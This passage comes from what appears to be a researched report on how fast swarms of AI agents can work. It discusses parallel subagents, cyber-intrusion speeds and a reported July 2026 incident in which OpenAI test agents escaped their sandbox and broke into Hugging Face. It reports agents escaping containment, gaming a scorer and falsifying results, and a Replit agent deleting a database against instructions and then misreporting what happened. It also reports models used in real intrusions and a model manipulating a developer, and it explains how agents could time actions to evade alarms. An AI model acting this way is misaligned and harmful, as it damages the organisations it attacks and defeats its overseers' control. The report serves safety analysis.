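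The parallel speed-up multiplies the serial one. If each agent works ten times as fast as a person and a team finishes 4.5 times as fast as one agent, the team does 45 hours of human-equivalent work in an hour, which is more than a working week. A hundred agents would do 1,000 hours of useful work in an hour only if nearly all of it could be split among them.

### Many attempts at once

Dividing one job is only one use of subagents. An orchestrator can also give all of them the same job and keep whichever attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

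1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all of them fail. With *p* = 1%, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. One agent making 100 ten-minute attempts in a row would need nearly 17 hours. A hundred agents need ten minutes.

Independence is a strong assumption, because copies of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots and may all try the same wrong thing. Suppose a burglar's tool opens one brand of lock 10% of the time and never opens any other, and one house in ten has that brand. An attempt on a random house succeeds 1% of the time, but a hundred attempts on that same house still succeed only about 10% of the time, because nine houses in ten have a lock the tool can never open. Similarly, models in MirrorCode failed to rebuild some large programs however often they tried. Giving each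 subagent different instructions, tools or models would make the attempts more independent.

The orchestrator also has to recognise a success. That's easy with a password, which either works or doesn't, but much harder with a business plan. Suppose a checker accepts every good answer but also 5% of bad ones. If 100 attempts each have a 1% chance of success, it will accept about one good answer and five bad ones, so the orchestrator will probably pick a bad one.

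Failed attempts can have consequences too. Suppose each attempt to break into a system has a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of setting off an alarm, and the owner stops everything at the first alarm. A single agent that keeps trying succeeds before the alarm only about a third of the time. If 100 agents each try once at the same time, and an attempt takes less time than the owner needs to respond, the alarm comes too late and the chance that at least one succeeds returns to 63%. A single agent can't match this by working longer, because the first alarm ends its attempts.

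### When a team does worse

Moonshot tested its own product on tasks that suit it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, offers a more controlled comparison of single agents with teams arranged in four ways. *Independent* agents work alone, and the system simply joins their answers together. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator directs and checks the other agents. *Decentralised* agents discuss the problem with each other, and a *hybrid* team has both an orchestrator and some discussion.

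Kim and colleagues tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests, for a total of 260 combinations. They kept the tools and prompts the same and gave each team the same total budget of steps as a single agent, so each team member got fewer steps. The table shows the relative change in score from a single agent to a team. For example, the best result on the finance test, +81%, is a rise from 34.9% of tasks to 63.1%.

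| Test | Kind of work | Teams compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | A junior analyst's research | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

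The finance tasks are easy to split. One agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news, and neither needs the other's results until the end. PlanCraft's tasks are short chains of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The first two agents contributed nothing and used up part of the budget.

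Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks that a single agent already got right more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, subagents will add less on any given task as models improve. But the threshold rests on only six tests. One of them, PlanCraft, was also hard to split, and a single agent scored 56.8% on it, so it's difficult to tell which of the two explains the result. The statistical model behind these patterns explains only about 37% of the variation in results, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that the researchers held back to test it.

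In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with central checking. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. The teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Kim and colleagues held the amount of computation constant and measured accuracy, not how soon each team finished, which limits what their results show about short windows. Someone in a hurry with money to spend would give every subagent a full computing budget. When the window is short, a team that is slightly less accurate but finishes in a fifth of the time could also be better. So the losses on PlanCraft are good evidence that splitting a sequential task is wasteful, but the results near zero on other tests don't show that subagents are useless there.

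*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose as the agents used more tokens to coordinate. Total token use kept rising beyond eight agents, and a team of that size wasn't necessarily the fastest.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. In May 2026, he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The job took 11 days, and he was the only engineer supervising it (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that hands out tasks to agents, with about 64 agents running at once at the peak.

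Sumner believes that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or about 6,240 hours of work at 40 hours a week each. The agents took 264 hours of wall-clock time, a speed-up of about 24. One agent rebuilding gotree had a speed-up of between 6 and 49, so 64 agents were not obviously faster than one, relative to people. The comparison is rough because Bun is more than 30 times the size of gotree, its users depend on it every day, and Sumner's estimate is an informed guess by an employee of the company that sells the model.

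Part of the reason is that most of the 64 agents weren't writing new code. They worked in 16 parallel groups of four. In each group, one agent made a change, two looked for faults in it and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught serious faults in code that looked plausible and compiled.

The order of the phases mattered more. Before the translation, Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for it with Claude, and tried them on three files. The agents then translated all 1,448 files in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. They spent around 12 more hours clearing about 16,000 errors that stopped the program from compiling. They couldn't run it, find out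 what was broken or start repairing it on three operating systems until those errors were gone. Even if the translation had taken no time, the project would have lasted about nine days.

Agents also got in each other's way. About two minutes into the main run, one agent set aside all uncommitted changes in the shared folder, another brought some back, and a third erased everything uncommitted. A separate copy of the project for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided them among four copies and banned the commands that had caused the trouble. Later, a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times. The agents also once made compiler errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and a few hours later the agents stopped doing this.

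The project could check its results unusually well because Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks. The suite was written in a third language, so it worked on the new version unchanged. All of the tests passed before Sumner merged the code. Users and developers have since found 19 faults that the port introduced, all now fixed. Most jobs have nothing like this test suite, and without one, the same approach would have produced a million lines of code with little indication of whether they worked.

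### Cost, capacity and duplicated work

At list prices, the port cost about $165,000, or $625 an hour. That would be about $10 per agent per hour if 64 agents had run throughout, compared with about $18 for the gotree run. At those rates, running 100 agents for ten minutes would cost roughly $170 to $300. Cost therefore does little to limit what a swarm can do in a short window, although a long project with a large team is expensive.

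Capacity can be a tighter limit on how many agents run in parallel. A company that runs a swarm needs enough free processors, and providers normally limit how many tokens each customer can use per minute. A hundred agents that each generate 60 tokens a second need 360,000 tokens a minute. An account limited to 90,000 could run only 25 of them at full speed at once.

Even without such a limit, agents spend much of their time not generating text. The Bun port produced 690 million output tokens in 11 days, an average of about 726 a second. About 11 agents generating text nonstop at the ordinary speed of Claude Fable 5.1 would have produced as much. The team spent the rest of its time reading, running tools and waiting for the disk, and at times fewer agents were running.

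Parallel subagents can also duplicate each other's work. If 100 agents each choose one of 100 leads at random, they will investigate only about 63 of them on average, because some agents will choose the same lead. An orchestrator can avoid this by assigning the leads, but it then has to read all 100 reports. That reading is on the critical path, and it grows with the number of agents.

### One episode or many?

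When a developer scores only the final result, the subagents' work is part of the orchestrator's episode under Carlsmith's definition, because the decision to start a subagent affects the score through what the subagent does. *Kimi K2.5* also describes a run as one episode whose stages include the subagents.

Redwood Research's definition, the set of actions that share reward, fits slightly less well because Moonshot's subagents are fixed copies, so no reward reinforces what they do. For the orchestrator, they are more like very capable tools. A reward-seeking orchestrator could still gain just as much, since it benefits from their work whether or not their actions are reinforced.

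How subagents are scored in training affects whether they would help with a plan to cheat. If training adjusts every agent according to one shared score, a reward-seeking subagent has the same reason as the orchestrator to raise that score. If the developer scores each subtask separately, such a subagent has reason to make its own part look good, even at the expense of the whole. An orchestrator that wanted accomplices might then get 100 subagents that each report success whether or not they succeeded. But it may not need knowing accomplices, because a subagent that sees only its own instructions could do its part of a harmful plan without knowing the plan.

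A hundred subagents that each work for ten minutes at ten times human speed do about 167 hours of human-equivalent work, roughly four working weeks, if none of it is wasted. To limit the work in an episode, a developer has to cap the number of subagents or the total number of steps. A cap on critical steps alone, like Moonshot's, encourages the orchestrator to fit more work into the same time.

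## Access to computer systems within minutes and hours

A fast agent with many subagents has the biggest advantage where nothing external makes it wait, and computer networks impose almost no waiting. A server normally answers a request within milliseconds, at any hour. A program that works on one machine will usually work on every machine with the same software, and copying it takes almost no effort. One credential, such as a password or digital key, can also give remote access to many machines, because organisations give their administrators accounts that work almost everywhere.

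Feminella and Keyes (2026) found that 47% of the incidents they studied for *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, the annual report of the security company ReliaQuest, began with high-privilege access. A weak credential can also lead to full control. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* describes an attack on an Amazon cloud account in November 2025. The attacker found test credentials in a publicly readable storage folder, used them to get more powerful ones, and had full administrative access after eight minutes. The security company Sysdig, which investigated the attack, found strong signs that a language model had helped the attacker explore the account, write code and make decisions.

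### Entry, spread, control and staying in

An intrusion has roughly four stages. The intruder gets into one machine (entry), moves from there to others (spread), gains enough authority to read, change or lock what matters (control), and keeps that access without the owner noticing (staying in).

Breaking into a system varies more in length than spreading through the network or taking control of it. It can take seconds with a stolen password or a known flaw that the owner hasn't fixed, but months if the intruder first has to discover an unknown flaw. Spreading and taking control often take minutes once the intruder has a good credential, but much longer if the owner has limited what each account can do.

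An intruder can create a hidden account in a moment to keep access to a system, but the account's value depends on how long it goes unnoticed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Canadian Government Data Stolen By Chinese Hackers* reports that state-sponsored groups compromised at least 20 Canadian government networks and kept their access over four years. The Canadian authorities believe the groups spent a lot of time and money learning how those networks worked. An agent with a one-hour window could set up long-term access but would have no time to benefit from it.

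### The Slammer worm

The fastest intrusions on record were carried out by worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without anyone's help. These intrusions needed no intelligence while they were under way. The Slammer worm of January 2003, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and infected at least 75,000 in total.

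Each copy of Slammer picked internet addresses at random and sent itself to them. A worm like this follows a logistic curve:

d*a*/d*t* = *K* · *a* · (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and *K* is the initial rate at which each infected machine infects others. While *a* is small, growth is exponential and the doubling time is ln 2 / *K*. Later, more copies reach machines that already have the worm, so growth slows, which the factor (1 − *a*) represents.

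With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the formula predicts that spreading from one machine in 75,000 to 90% of them takes about 2 minutes 45 seconds. Slammer took longer because its copies soon sent more traffic than parts of the internet could carry, so they slowed each other down. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled about every 37 minutes, so the same growth would take about 12 hours. It was slower because it had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, while Slammer was limited only by how fast each machine could send data.

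Many sites blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards but too late to limit infections because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. They added that a subtler worm could have stopped sending after ten minutes and stayed hidden on the infected machines. Defenders might then have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

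The ten minutes cover only the execution. A researcher had discovered the flaw six months earlier, and Microsoft had already released a fix, so the worm's author had plenty of time to prepare. Slammer also couldn't choose a particular company to attack or try something else when an approach failed. An agent can do both, but it needs seconds for each decision, so it can't spread at Slammer's speed if it makes decisions about every machine. To spread that fast, it would have to write a program that spreads without further decisions. It would need enough time to find a suitable flaw and write the program, but spreading it might add only a few minutes.

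### How fast intruders moved in 2025

Security companies measure *breakout time*, which is how long an intruder takes to spread from the first system they enter to another. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's average for the same year was 34 minutes, down from 48 in 2024, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-driven cyber attacks now breach networks in minutes* (2026).

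Attackers can steal data just as quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports that the fastest theft in ReliaQuest's records took 6 minutes, down from 4 hours 29 minutes the year before. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, describes an intrusion in which attackers began extracting data within four minutes of getting in.

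These are vendors' figures from their own cases, and both companies sell protection against fast attacks. Most of the attackers were people using automated tools, so the averages don't show what an AI agent can do alone. ReliaQuest says that 80% of ransomware groups use AI or automation, but that category includes simple scripts as well as agents. Average breakout times also leave out intruders who never got past the first machine. In the 27-second case, the attacker almost certainly had the next step ready before entering, since a person could barely read the first results in that time.

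The figures are still a useful baseline. Human attackers with ordinary tools already spread through networks in about half an hour, so an agent doesn't need to be superhuman to do the same within an hour.

### Intrusions by AI agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents the first large case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

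The report gives example times for two parts of the operation. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, working out how to use it, getting in and exploring, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the second, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Together that is 3 to 10 hours for the agent and at most half an hour for the person. The much shorter breakout times are consistent with these figures because they are measured only from entry and don't include sorting the stolen data.

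If agents worked on 30 targets in parallel and each target needed half an hour of a person's attention, two people could supervise the work in one working day.

The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless, and gave them to subagents without access to the wider plan.

Claude's mistakes also slowed the group. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's investigation also took far longer than any of the attack stages the company timed. It needed ten days after detecting the campaign to map its full extent, and banned accounts as it found them.

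Eight months later, an agent seems to have carried out most of an intrusion in less than an hour. On 10 May 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker enter through a vulnerable data-analysis program reachable from the internet. The attacker then found one credential after another, reached an internal database and copied its contents. The last stage took less than two minutes.

*AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) summarises why the researchers believe an agent made the decisions as it went along. The commands adapted to a database that the attacker hadn't identified in advance, and their format was better suited to a program reading the output than to a person. Later steps used the results of earlier ones, and the commands included a stray planning note. This is good evidence against a fixed script, but it is inferred from traces on the victim's side, which can't show what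 instructions a person gave the agent. Alger describes the whole attack as AI-driven, while Sysdig claims this only for the steps after the first machine was compromised.

### Simulated networks

Tests give clearer evidence of what an agent does alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, sets them tasks that involve finding and exploiting flaws. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to finish a task that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours. That is about 70 times faster, which is above the range for rebuilding gotree, but it is based on a single task and an estimated human time.

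Attacking a whole network takes longer because each step depends on earlier ones. AISI tests this with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to reach a goal step by step. The range called The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company, from first exploration to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Zero Energy, a newer and much better protected range, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research.

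| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | About 20 machines in four subnets | Separate corporate, management and research domains |
| Route to the goal | 32 steps planned by AISI | No planned route |
| Protection | Weak | Endpoint protection, secured internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators |
| Solved by | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs, then 6 of 10 with a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
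| Median clock time | AISI reports tokens, not hours | GPT-6.2 Astra: 15.4 hours; GPT-6 Astra: 42.6 hours |
| People defending it | None | None |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results for The Last Ones, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports those for the newer version and GPT-5.5. In the first round, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. At the newer version's success rate, an attacker who sent agents against ten similar networks at once could expect to take over about six.

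Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $11 an hour, which implies a run of about 15 hours. If Mythos Preview used tokens at the same rate, its full budget of 100 million on The Last Ones would last about 21 hours. This is only a rough ceiling, since the models differ and a successful run may use less than the budget.

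The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to solve AISI's range, presumably in its fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

An attack that took the median 15.4 hours would not finish in an afternoon, but it could finish between Friday evening and Monday morning. Faster hardware could shorten it. If generating text took half of the time, generating it 14 times faster would cut the run to about 8 hours. If it took 90%, roughly its share in Cerebras's tests on office and exam tasks, the run would take about 2.5 hours. The true share is probably well below 90%, because an intruder has to wait for scans and other tools to finish.

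Several features of Zero Energy made it easier than a real target. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for credentials, and a configuration error let the models reach protected services more directly than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users. But better tools around the model or a larger budget might have improved the results, which AISI describes as a lower bound.

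AISI's tests have also shown that agents don't always stay inside a simulation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports on 122 runs in late July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer, though nobody had asked it to. Even a short test with a narrow goal can therefore affect people outside the test.

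### Damage without control

The Slammer worm carried no instructions to harm anything, but its traffic overloaded networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failed cash machines and disrupted terminals at an emergency call centre among the effects. The worm's author gained nothing from these disruptions.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally caused even wider damage when it sent its customers a faulty update to its security software, which has deep access to the computers it protects. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and some companies took days to recover. Anyone who controlled a similar update system could cause similar damage just as quickly, without having to break into each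 customer's network.

Coding agents can cause damage with access that their users have given them. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The agent already had permission to change the database. With such permission, an agent can delete a company's data within seconds, without an attacker having to break in and spread through its systems.

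Repairing a system takes much longer than damaging it. Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November 2026 and restored the service three days later, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). In both cases, officials took the systems offline to protect them, so detecting an intruder can itself lead to days or weeks of disruption.

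### When someone is defending the network

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, which is the main reason to doubt that the results apply to real companies. In The Last Ones, a model can set off any number of alarms without consequence. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigates alerts or shuts the intruder out. A model that succeeds after hours of noisy trial and error might lose access in the first few minutes on a well-defended network.

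Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the tests are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that he also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help. Many companies have no capable security team, or none working overnight. GTG-1002 and the attacker in the Sysdig case also broke into real organisations, despite whatever defences those organisations had.

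The outcome depends largely on how quickly defenders contain an intrusion by cutting off the intruder's access. ReliaQuest reports that containment takes an average of four minutes with AI agents and 16 hours without automation. Sixteen hours is about 28 times the average breakout time it reports, 34 minutes, and slightly longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. A company that takes that long to respond manually could therefore notice an attack as it begins and still lose control of its network before shutting the intruder out.

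ReliaQuest sells the automation, so its figures need some caution. It also published a version of the announcement with the phrase "up to 16 hours on average", which is hard to interpret. For 2024, ReliaQuest reported 6.3 hours without automation and as little as 3 minutes with it. Manual response is unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year, so the figures may depend heavily on which customers and incidents the company counted. But the gap between manual and automated response is large in both years.

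Containment times are also usually measured from the moment the intruder is detected. Suppose an agent needs 50 minutes to copy a database and sets off an alarm after 10. An automated system that responds in four minutes stops it at minute 14, with most of the database still uncopied. If the first alarm comes at minute 48, the same response comes two minutes too late. Avoiding suspicious actions can therefore gain an agent more time than working faster, although caution may make the attack take longer.

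Companies have good reasons not to automate every response. Defenders could block Slammer's traffic safely because few important services used the same port. Moore and colleagues warn that if the worm had used ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. Software that can disconnect a company's machines within minutes can also disconnect the wrong ones, and an attacker may be able to trigger it. A company can reduce this risk by letting the software isolate a single laptop automatically but requiring a person's approval to shut down a payment system, although this gives an attacker more time to act in the payment system.

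## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, hour by hour

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. About 700 agents took part. In less than 13 hours, they went from running one command on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, Hugging Face's network had a security team and real users.

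*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. OpenAI published a technical report with a table of timed events, and Hugging Face published its own timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length.

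These accounts may contain errors. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers sometimes noticed late, and they can't rule out that it misled them. At least 96 transcripts contain results that agents falsified, though every case the researchers found was a small, obvious test. They reconstructed most of their timestamps, so the rounded times below are approximate. OpenAI chose which dates they could study and could remove confidential details, and they did not check OpenAI's own report.

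### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, that proves it broke in. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough computing budget to run for days. It had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

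Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw gives no way to reach the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs have this problem, and OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

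OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but all of them could install software from one shared package store. Agents with impossible tasks searched this store for another way to pass, found flaws in it and used them to reach the internet. They also discovered that they could leave messages for each other in the store.

### From a request for help to a general cheat

At about 23:00 UTC on Wednesday 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 asked for help. It had worked out that its task was impossible, because the target program discarded the output of the faulty code before anything else could use it. Its message started the main message board. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

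Within an hour of the first message, another agent had suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task from public information. A third agent later checked the method against a real flag, and it worked. Greenblatt (2026) says in a blog post that the agents had this general cheat within four hours.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI checked only whether the flag was right, so the agents could have stopped there and got full marks by submitting the one they had calculated. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the specified flaw. Nearly everything they did over the next four days followed from this mistake. Running more agents didn't help correct it, probably because copies of one model share the same blind spots.

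About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It took over the first agent's notes and started assigning work to other agents, mostly on ways to make a cheat look like an honest solution. On 9 July this coordinator sent about a fifth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

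### Two slow days and a fast night

The attack grew out of this search for information about the scorer. At about 08:00 on 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain records of similar tests, and asked whether anyone had a login. Nearly 26 hours later, at 09:41 on 10 July, another agent posted 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset.

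The rest of that Friday went slowly. Agents asked the owners of private datasets for access, and a few agreed, but others didn't reply. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots. Having hundreds of agents to look for other ways in didn't make the owners answer sooner.

At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials got a Hugging Face server to reveal some of its internal files, including credentials for the company's own systems. Those credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. Agents spent the next eleven hours trying to turn this access into control of a server. At 16:07, one of them ran its own command on a Hugging Face machine for the first time.

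The agents moved much faster after that. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, they had full control of one underlying machine by 19:53. At 22:43, a stolen credential gave them administrator rights in several clusters, which are groups of machines run as one system. Hugging Face had mistakenly given the account behind that credential far too much authority. OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours covers the period from the first command at 16:07 to early Sunday, when agents showed that they could also make changes in other clusters.

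At about 01:30 on Sunday, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the researchers identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Nobody has explained why. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because the agents hadn't discussed running out of budget together. The remaining agents kept going, downloading a private 731-megabyte dataset on Sunday and copying Hugging Face's source code just after midnight. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action was at 14:14.

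### Fewer than three actions a minute

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, from 02:28 on 9 July to that last one. This is just under 108 hours, so the average was 2.7 actions a minute. The daily counts in noze's summary show how uneven the pace was:

| Day | Recovered actions | Per minute | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2.9 | Getting out of the test environment |
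| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 | Looking for a way in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 | Entering and spreading |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 | Using stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 1.3 | Copying data |

None of these rates is superhuman. One person can type three short commands a minute for an hour, and a few people working in shifts could do it for 108 hours. Most of the actions also failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Even on Saturday evening, the agents took nearly two hours to get from their first command on one server to confirmed control of several, whereas criminals take 29 minutes on average to spread to a second system, according to CrowdStrike.

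However, the count covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover from its logs and from an outside machine that the agents used as a base. It leaves out most of the work, including the reasoning behind each action, the experiments inside OpenAI and the messages on the board, which came to about ten a minute. Suppose each of the 1,300 transcripts has a million tokens, of which the agent wrote a tenth and read the rest. A single agent writing 60 tokens a second would need 25 days to write that much. Many transcripts were several times longer, so the actual time could be months.

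Speed therefore mattered more for working out what to try than for trying it. Pursuing many ideas at once seems to have mattered more than either. Most attempts failed, so the attack depended on having many others under way and on agents switching quickly when one worked. Hugging Face similarly said that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. Before the server exposed its files on Saturday morning, about a fifth of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents active there in that period joined in, most within hours.

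The agents' persistence also contributed to the attack. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task, and that they were more likely to join the message board if they had a larger reasoning budget. They also worked through the night and the weekend. The research model accounted for 95% of the attackers, but without knowing how many agents of each model OpenAI started, we can't tell whether this is further evidence that training for persistence made the attack more likely.

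Wijk and colleagues couldn't rerun the same agents without a way to communicate, because OpenAI had locked the research model away after the incident. So it's hard to say how far a single persistent agent would have got.

### Why so many agents joined

OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think most agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most had both motives. The researchers had no time to check these classifications closely. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help and were hoping to find something useful.

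The transcripts are strong evidence against Forlini's suggestion that the models may not have regarded any of this as cheating. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One of them concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One found that it could send email from a machine its group had broken into, and asked on the board whether it should write to the owner of a dataset. Another agent in the group objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none tried to.

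### What a lone agent couldn't have done

The agents learned some things that no single agent could have learned, however fast. ExploitGym's grading software runs only after an agent submits its answer, and submitting ends the agent's run, so an agent working alone can never see how its answer is graded. But an agent could leave behind a small program that would message the others on the board when grading began. The first attempts, on 9 July, mostly produced false alarms. On 11 July, one agent's program reported the first part of the exact command that started the grading software.

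The agent that did this gained nothing from it and might have failed its own task if the program had interfered with the grading. Other experiments were riskier. On 9 July, one agent agreed to try something that could crash its own environment and promised to report the result, but it never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. One run was lost, but the warning kept hundreds of others from making the same mistake.

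The coordinator made this systematic by appointing recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to take part in experiments that would probably ruin their chances. Recruiters could be pushy. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off for two hours, another pressed it to keep its word because the result would save hundreds of others.

Agents that give up their own score for a group don't much resemble the theory's reward-on-the-episode seeker, but many of the volunteers believed they had little to lose. They had already seen a calculated flag and expected to be disqualified for it by a transcript check that didn't exist. The agent that first proposed leaving a reporting program behind removed its own shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together when they have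 an official tool for it, and thinks this habit carried over to the board.

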